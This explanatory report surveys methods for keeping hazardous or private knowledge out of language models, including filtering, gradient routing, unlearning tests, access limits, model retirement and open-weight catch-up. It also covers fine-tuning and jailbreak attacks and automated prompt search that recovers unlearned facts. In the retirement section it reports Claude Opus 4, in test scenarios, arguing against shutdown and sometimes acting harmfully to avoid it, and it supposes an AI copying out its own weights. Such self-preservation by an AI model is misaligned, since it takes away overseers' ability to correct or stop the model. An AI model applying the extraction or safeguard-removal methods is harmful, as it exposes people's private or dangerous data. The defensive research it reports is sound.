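Researchers can't publish a test made of real weapons instructions, so many use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test about harmless facts closely related to hazardous ones. Subject experts wrote its biology part, WMDP-Bio, which covers topics such as virology and the viruses that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. A model that can't answer these questions presumably lacks the more dangerous knowledge related to them. Researchers can use a matching collection of 24,453 documents to try to remove the subject from a model or to teach it again.

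Random guessing on these four-option questions scores 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The paper introduces two stricter versions. The first drops the questions that three other models had guessed from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second, with 1,076 questions, separately calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, so the model never sees the options side by side.

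Even a fair WMDP-Bio score measures only factual knowledge. The test doesn't cover interpreting images or using tools, which someone planning an attack might also need a model to do. A low score also doesn't rule out hazardous knowledge on topics the questions miss. Models with a few hundred million parameters are too weak for the test to be informative, so most of the experiments below measure how well a model predicts text on a harmless subject such as medicine or biology.

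### Filtering documents

O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about hazardous biology before training:

1. A language model extracts key terms from the WMDP documents to make a blocklist.
2. Software searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and judges whether each is about the target subject or only shares its vocabulary.
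4. The developer removes the documents that score above a threshold and trains a new model on what remains.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the third step and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the main training set. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, and scored around chance on the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the other options.

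The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the WMDP documents. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguards they tested.

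The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the harder obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much text, or what quality of text, an attacker would need to teach a model genuinely hazardous knowledge.

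Filtering also seems to work better on some targets than others. Earlier experiments that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive doesn't depend on any particular piece of knowledge.

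### Filtering tokens

A document filter can't remove one paragraph without discarding the whole article. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medicine while keeping biology, a closely related subject. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" can mean an infection or a computer program. They tried two ways of handling the tokens it flagged. With loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token but doesn't learn to predict it. With removal, the software also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

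The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect scores in other subjects.

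An attacker who fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical performance after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

A model trained on data with medical tokens removed can still learn to recognise medical questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford gave their models the same refusal training, and the token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so a developer who plans to add refusals later has a further reason to filter by token.

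Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove anything doubtful compensates for this, but removes more harmless text and lowers performance in every area.

### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Labelling errors are one reason to consider alternatives to filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of its targets, but only 44% of the documents it flags are targets. The paper's method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), trains the model on the flagged text but controls where the model stores what it learns.

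Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a larger set of units that process each token separately. SGTM sets a few of these aside:

1. Before training, the developer reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in each layer for the subject, in this case biology.
2. When the training text is labelled as biology, the model uses all its weights to make predictions, but the software updates only the reserved ones.
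3. For a sample of text labelled as something else, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the others learn to work without them.
4. On all remaining text, training proceeds as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. It reduced general ability by as much as training with 5% to 6% less computation would. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included biology articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. That took 92 million biology tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU. Relearning took 85 million tokens when a filter had removed only biology articles from the training data, and 92 million when a stricter filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles.

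SGTM was about as hard to undo as good filtering. It was slightly harder to undo than the weaker filter, but this may reflect its poorer general performance. When the researchers compared it with a filtered model that was equally weak on other subjects, the difference disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning. The stronger argument for SGTM is that it learned from the medicine and chemistry articles that the strict filter discarded, while picking up less biology from them than an ordinary model would.

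It also copes better with missing labels. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, although it had read 144 million unlabelled ones. The leakage was

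965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With a filter, all 144 million tokens would have counted as ordinary training text. The explanation seems to be that once the reserved weights begin to specialise in Spanish, new Spanish text mostly changes those weights, even without a label. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest is very small.

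### One module for each subject

SGTM gives a developer two versions of a model, with and without one subject. Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which add one small module per subject to every layer. For an input x and four subjects, the expanded part of the layer computes

output = core(x) + m₁ module₁(x) + m₂ module₂(x) + m₃ module₃(x) + m₄ module₄(x)

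where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 configurations from one training run. With filtering, a developer would have to train 16 models.

On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module but updates the core only half the time, so the module learns most of what is specific to virology. On a batch of general text, training always updates the core and, one time in five, also switches on a random module, so the core learns to work with or without a module.

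Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million core parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text. They added 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. They tested six of the 16 configurations: no modules on, each module on alone, and all four on together.

They scored each model by asking when an ordinary model, trained on everything, had reached the same loss. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 matches it halfway through training. Roland and colleagues report these averages over the five configurations with at most one module on:

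| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtered model with an adapter per subject | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt appears to remove knowledge best, but most of that knowledge comes back when someone retrains the model. The adapters do as well as GRAM and are more familiar, so the case for GRAM depends on two further tests. With every module on, GRAM scored 0.90 on general text, while the model with all its adapters on fell to 0.76. When the researchers hid half of the labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. Retraining narrowed that advantage, raising GRAM to 0.76 while the others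 stayed at about 0.85.

The scores behind these averages varied widely by subject. With only the virology module on, the score was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. This means that without its cybersecurity module, the model still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model does about three quarters of the way through training. The adapter method left almost as much cybersecurity ability, so the problem isn't specific to GRAM. The general text included a lot of computer code and research papers, which probably taught the model much of what it needed to predict cybersecurity papers.

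Roland and colleagues also trained versions from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With only virology kept, GRAM's score on removed subjects fell from 0.70 at the smallest size to 0.42 at the largest, and its score after retraining fell from 1.09 to 0.45. Part of the drop after retraining comes from the test's design, because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per removed subject, which is a smaller share of a large model's training data than of a small one's. They also did only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

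These scores compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Anyone trying to limit misuse also needs to know a model's absolute ability, because that is what an attacker can use.

### Suppressing a subject throughout training

A filtered model can still pick up some of the subject from the text that remains. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use part of the discarded text to push back against this:

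1. A classifier scores every document for medical content, and the developer removes the highest-scoring ones until 20% of the tokens are gone.
2. The developer trains the model on the rest in the usual way.
3. After every 50 ordinary steps, the software takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

Gradient ascent does less damage here than when used alone, perhaps because ordinary training between the suppression steps maintains the model's other abilities. The software also has to keep separate running averages for the two kinds of update. When Glarou and Jaggi used shared averages instead, general performance barely changed, but the damage to biology was many times greater.

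In the largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, DETER raised the loss on general text by 0.01 compared with an unfiltered model, while filtering alone lowered it by 0.02. The loss on medical questions rose by 4.09 with DETER and 1.27 with filtering alone. The loss on biology questions also rose somewhat, by 0.59 with DETER and 0.44 with filtering alone.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

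| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The ratio rises steeply, even though the suppression setting was gentler for the largest model. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 20 novels' worth of text, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and Glarou and Jaggi call these amounts small. On medical questions, DETER's lead over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack. The results show that suppression can increase the data needed for retraining, but the amount is still small for anyone with a collection of suitable papers.

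The token counts for *Deep Ignorance* (300 million), SGTM (92 million) and DETER (2 million) can't be used to rank the methods. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions about hazardous biology, whereas the other two teams stopped when a model could predict ordinary text on their chosen subject as well as an unfiltered model. Some of what a model learns from PubMed is probably the style of a medical abstract, which takes few examples. The studies also used different models, subjects and training texts, and Glarou and Jaggi leave a direct comparison with SGTM to future work.

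### When a model can look the subject up

A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it in the context window. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness. An agent with a search tool could fetch the relevant documents itself.

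How serious this is depends on how much the model helps the user. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it offers little extra help when the dangerous information is easy to find, since the user could have searched for it without the model. That argument is weaker for information scattered across many technical papers, which a capable model might find and combine much faster than a novice could. Rathi and Radford also warn that more capable models may learn a subject from a few examples found in a search or in documents the filter missed.

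O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The resulting models resisted answering even when given the abstract, but none of their defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document. A company that hosts its own model can prevent the fine-tuning and monitor the searches, so the combination is more useful for hosted models than for those whose weights anyone can download.

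### Limiting access to an intact model

The other approach keeps the capability and restricts its use. A provider can train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that block dangerous prompts and replies, and place fewer restrictions on users it has vetted. For example, it could use the same weights for a public service that blocks advanced virology questions and a second service that answers them for approved biosecurity laboratories.

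Access limits are much easier to change after release than training filters. With short-lived tokens, a provider can end a laboratory's access within minutes of withdrawing its approval. If a new kind of misuse appears, the provider can update a classifier without retraining the main model. A developer who finds a gap in a training filter may have to repeat pretraining to close it. Access limits also keep the full model available for legitimate research, and they can cover harmful behaviour that can't be traced to any set of documents.

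But the capability is still in the weights after the laboratory loses access. An attacker can reach it by stealing the weights or by using a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around the safeguards. Roland and colleagues add that providers have to retune refusals and classifiers for every release, and that vetting usually applies to a whole account. A laboratory approved for its work on viruses may therefore also get the model's full cybersecurity skills.

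If a model never learned a piece of knowledge, a jailbreak can't extract it from the weights. This is the best argument for filtering training data, and it matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because the provider's access limits then no longer apply. But legitimate users lose the knowledge too.

Some designs combine the two approaches. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. The developer could make the second by training the first on the missing subject, instead of starting from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving a filtered model a database of sensitive documents only when it works for a trusted user, which turns its ability to look things up into an advantage. With GRAM, a provider could install the virology module only on the servers that approved laboratories use. A jailbreak on the public service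 then couldn't switch the module on, and the provider could withdraw the module as quickly as any other form of access. The provider would still have to guard the module file.

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers already use basic data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that the developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked, so outsiders can't judge the result. The published tests of token filtering, SGTM, GRAM and DETER all use research models with at most 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not applied it to its production models. Roland and colleagues tested their GRAM models before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so it is unclear whether the modules would stay separate through that stage.

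## Retiring models, and copies that cannot be recalled

Access limits leave a model running for somebody. A developer that hosts its own model can go further and retire it, but "retirement" can mean any of four events:

- The developer removes the model from its app, so people can't choose it in a chat window any more.
- It closes the API, so other companies' software can't send the model requests.
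- Its own staff and internal systems stop using the model.
- It deletes the weights, including every checkpoint and backup.

The first three each reduce the number of people who could extract memorised text from the model, but only the fourth, deletion, can end the exposure window. Even deletion may do little to limit a dangerous capability, because the replacement model is usually more capable.

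### From the app to the API

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In November 2026, OpenAI's list of planned API shutdowns had GPT-4o ending on 14 January 2027, eleven months after it left ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 wasn't on that list, so retiring it from ChatGPT leaves it available to API customers with no announced end date.

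| Model | Removal from ChatGPT | API shutdown | Notice of API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |

A model can also leave the API before it leaves ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had already left the API when OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice of its removal. Users of o3 got 90 days' notice.

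OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models from its API and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-4o got three months' notice, and the list gives no reason. A customer on OpenAI's community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". An operator should therefore record the announced date in its inventory rather than one calculated from the policy.

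Developers give notice before retiring a model so that customers have time to move their software, but this delays the removal of a model that exposes secrets or personal data. If a developer discovers on 1 March that a model recites someone's medical letter, and gives the usual six months' notice, API customers can extract the letter until 1 September. An output filter could suppress the letter in the meantime.

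Some people can still use a model after its official retirement date. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown. Microsoft sets its own retirement schedule for the OpenAI models it offers through its Azure cloud service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but all paying users of its app can still use the model and others can request it through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Judging what a retirement has achieved requires knowing who can still send the model a prompt and who still holds the weights.

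### Keeping the weights or deleting them

In November 2025 Anthropic promised not to take the last step. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) pledges to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons for concern about retiring models:

- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
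- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models may have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason.
- The prospect of replacement can make a model behave badly. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down, and sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way to prevent it.

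Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model in service. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. It describes preserving the weights as a low-cost step that keeps open the option of bringing a model back.

Research is the most straightforward reason to keep a retired model's weights, since nobody can run a new experiment on a deleted model. The argument from the models' own interests is less certain. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* calls the pledge to preserve weights a good precedent but expresses doubt that storing them does much for a model directly.

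The security case for deleting a retired model is that nobody can steal deleted weights. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines that Anthropic discovers a model with dangerous abilities, such as building biological weapons, and has to shut it down quickly. An outsider might steal the stored weights, or the AI itself might copy them out. He argues that if the danger were severe enough, Anthropic should break its promise to preserve the weights and delete them.

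Even a small risk of theft adds up over a company's lifetime. If the chance of losing a stored model were 1% a year (an invented figure), the chance over 20 years would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

For most capabilities, the harm from such a theft falls as the model ages, which weakens the case for deletion. A model's hacking skills, for example, matter less once anyone can download a model that is better at hacking. Memorised personal data doesn't become harmless in the same way, and a medical letter may be as sensitive in 20 years as it is now.

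The pledge also conflicts with unlearning. If Anthropic removed someone's record from a public model and released the corrected version, the pledge would still cover the earlier version, which contains the record. A regulator or court with the power to order erasure could override the pledge.

A developer can reduce, but not eliminate, the conflict between preserving a retired model and limiting how long its secrets and dangerous capabilities persist. Serving a model requires working copies on many machines, but preserving it requires only a few, which can be encrypted and kept offline. The developer could divide the decryption key among several people and destroy it in an emergency. This would make the model unrecoverable as long as no unencrypted copy remained on an old server.

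### Copies outside the developer's control

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, share them and run them in private. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Honest users also benefit from this permanence, because no company can change or withdraw their copy of the model.

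The developer can later delete the official download and publish a corrected version. Fewer new users then get the old weights, but existing copies still work as before. A fix reaches everyone only if it comes before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Even then, someone with the weights can often train the safeguards away, although filtering the model's training data makes this harder.

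**Fine-tuned descendants.** People who download a model often fine-tune it and publish the result. Each descendant starts from the parent's weights, so it may keep the parent's memorised text and capabilities. Later corrections to the parent don't reach it unless its maintainer repeats the fine-tuning on the corrected parent. A website that hosts models could remove a model's descendants if their publishers had recorded which parent they used.

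A developer that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models has much more control. OpenAI shuts these models down on the same schedule as their base models.

**Stolen weights.** Deleting the original weights after a theft prevents them from being stolen again, but the thief still has a copy. The developer can replace any credentials the intruder used, revoke live credentials that the model may have memorised, and warn the people most at risk. If the thief took only an encrypted file, the developer can make it unreadable by destroying the key before the thief obtains it.

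**Models trained on another model's outputs.** A competitor can copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In a process called distillation, it sends the model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar replies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* quotes Anthropic's claim that they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

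Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses MiniMax of using over 13 million exchanges with Claude to copy its capabilities. It reports that when Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Retiring the old model would therefore not have stopped the copying. These are one company's accusations against a competitor, based partly on Anthropic's own account records.

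Closing the accounts prevents further collection, and if the developer acts early enough, the competitor has fewer examples to train on. But closing them can't remove anything from a model the competitor has already trained. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports Anthropic's warning that such a model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation copies selectively, however, so a phone number memorised by the original model passes to the new one only if it appears in the replies the competitor collects.

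### How soon others catch up

Even if a developer strictly limits access to a capability and never loses a copy of the model, someone else may publish a model that can do the same. Withholding the capability then protects people only until that release, or until another company offers it with weaker controls.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the highest-scoring open model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The estimate is the average time between each day and that earlier date.

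This is a lenient definition of catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap somewhat if the companies hosting the open models run them badly.

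AISI's July 2026 estimate covers hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

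The gap has not kept shrinking on every measure. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model, by then GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own hacking index.

### A timeline for one model

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and AISI counts its results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Adding each lag to that date gives a prediction of when an open model would match GPT-5.5.

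| Assumed lag | Source of the figure | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch's average, and AISI's short tasks | 23 August 2026 |
| 6 months | Epoch's stricter rule | 23 October 2026 |
| 7 months | AISI's simulated networks | 23 November 2026 |
| 10 months | The longest gap AISI measured in 2025 | 23 February 2027 |

The predictions span six months, even without considering which of GPT-5.5's abilities an open model has to match. AISI says its July result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, another closed model from that April.

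An average lag can also hide large differences between skills. For example, if open models match three skills after one, three and eight months, the average lag is four months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a real example. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, came out on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. It found that the model could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, but did so in only one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten.

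On a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let it run arbitrary code. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 had not yet caught up on this ability, so the length of its lag was still unknown. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness, which would fit with distillation's tendency to copy some abilities better than others.

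Abilities can also appear abruptly, while an index rises more smoothly. AISI built a well-defended simulated network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, a steady average lag wouldn't have shown which model would succeed first, and it can't show which open model will be the first to do so.

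The starting date is uncertain too. These estimates count from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the capability for months by then. If the developer withholds the model altogether, outsiders have no release date to count from.

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The protection this gives depends on how fast the fixes reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox that were public but not yet in users' browsers into working attacks for about $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*). Software makers that use the preparation time to repair flaws therefore also need to get fixes onto users' machines sooner after publishing them.

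## Testing whether removed material can be recovered

After training a model to unlearn a customer's phone number, a developer will probably check the result by asking the model for the number. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the number was removed. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but most tests use greedy decoding, which shows only the most likely token at each step. If unlearning makes the correct digits second most likely instead of most likely, the answer changes, but those digits are still more likely than almost all the alternatives. The model may also give the number when someone describes the customer without naming her.

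A test plan should therefore start with ordinary questions and move on to methods that need more access.

| Test | Access needed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased and multi-step questions | Ordinary use | Removal that works only for certain wordings |
| Many answers to one question | Ordinary use, repeated | Answers the model gives only occasionally |
| Automated search for prompts | Up to thousands of requests per question | Wordings that no human tester thought of |
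| Compression of the weights | A copy of the weights | Changes too small to survive rounding |
| Inspection of activations and token probabilities | A copy of the weights | Information that never reaches the answer |
| Further training | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | Knowledge that comes back without being taught again |

### Rephrased and multi-step questions

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate test questions from facts the model could state before unlearning. Their software queries the original model about a person, then about the things mentioned in its answers, and links the answers into a network of facts. It can then generate questions that take one step ("Who wrote *The Shining*?") or two ("Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?") to reach the same name. Building the network takes 228 to 1,942 model calls per person, but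 testers can reuse it for every unlearning method.

They applied 12 methods to Llama 3.1 8B, using well-known people from a benchmark called RWKU as targets.

| Steps in the question | Original model correct | Average after unlearning | Share of original score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 20.1% | 20% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 27.0% | 28% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 33.9% | 40% |

Longer questions were harder for the original model but easier for the unlearned ones. Replacing names in the two-step questions with aliases raised the average from 27.0% to 29.4%. The methods also damaged facts they should have kept, and accuracy on facts one step away from the target fell from 98.9% to 61.7%.

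Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's activations. For a one-step question, the model mostly identified the author in its middle layers. For a two-step question, it identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning may disrupt the direct route but leave the longer one working. Their main results have no comparison with a model never trained on information about these people, so some of the correct answers may be guesses.

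ULD, the method with the best overall score, shows the limits of testing only with questions. It trains a helper model on the material to be forgotten and subtracts the helper's predictions from the main model's. Hu and colleagues point out that this leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the helper.

Multi-step questions can also recover a removed fact if the model can infer it from related facts, a risk that *Do LLMs Really Forget?* warns about. A model retrained without the forget set might make the same inference, so recovering the fact this way counts as a failure only if the aim is to keep it secret.

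### Asking the same question many times

Chat services usually choose each token partly at random, so one question can produce many different answers. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of revealing a phone number, the chance that at least one of 100 answers reveals it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Asking a question repeatedly can expose removed material if that question has a 1% leak rate. But an average of 1% over 100 questions could instead mean that one question leaks every time and the rest never do, in which case asking again reveals nothing new. Testers therefore need to sample each question separately.

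Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a measure. For each question, the model gives k answers, and each gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals. The measure is the expected value of the highest score:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k) ]

Generating exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so they generated n = 200 for every question. If scoring is a simple yes or no and c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

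1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak. With 2 leaks among 200 answers, leak@10 is about 9.8%.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model after unlearning 20 of the 200 invented authors in TOFU. A separate model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. These are the results with unrestricted random sampling:

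| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The retrained model never saw these authors, yet it scored 0.622 with 128 answers per question, so much of the apparent leakage must be guessing. A rough way to allow for this is to calculate where the unlearned model falls between the retrained model and the original:

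(unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained)

For NPO at 128 answers, this is (0.745 − 0.622) / (0.886 − 0.622), or about 47%. For GradDiff it is about 81%. Both methods therefore left detectable knowledge behind, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

RULE is the researchers' own method. It repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and, when an answer leaks information meant to be removed, adds that answer to the forget set. Its very low score is useful if the aim is to prevent disclosure, but the score is far below the retrained model's, which is a sign of excessive removal.

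A correct guess can easily look like memory. Asked a question about real news, which bus number would replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel, the original model correctly answered 669. The model unlearned with NPO gave a nonsensical greedy answer, but 669 appeared among 64 randomly sampled answers. It also appeared among 64 answers from the retrained model, which had never seen the removed material.

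Sampling settings also affect how much leakage a test finds. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. On TOFU, sampling more answers hardly increased leakage when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature. A test at cautious settings is therefore weak evidence about a service that lets its users change them.

A clean result is also stronger evidence when it covers more answers. To conclude with 95% confidence that a question leaks less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 answers without a leak, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. However, testing more answers also makes a false alarm more likely. If the scoring software wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one leak among 100 harmless answers.

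### Searching for prompts automatically

An attacker can also use one language model to write prompts for another. In *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote variations of a question and scored the unlearned model's replies. The most promising prompts were then used to start the next round. The first round used 1,500 prompts, and all five rounds together used at most 4,220 per question.

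The experiment tested one-billion-parameter Llama models on 400 TOFU questions. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one reply revealed the answer. The middle column uses 1,000 random answers, taken without improving the prompt between attempts.

| Method | Original question | 1,000 answers | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0% | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| NPO | 4.8% | 18.8% | 36.3% |
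| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| IdkDPO | 0% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| IdkNLL | 0.5% | 3.3% | 22.0% |
| RMU | 0.3% | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.8% | 8.3% |

All seven methods looked successful on the original questions, so a developer who used only those questions would have missed most of these replies. However, some of REBEL's advantage over the sampling test may be because it could make about four times as many attempts.

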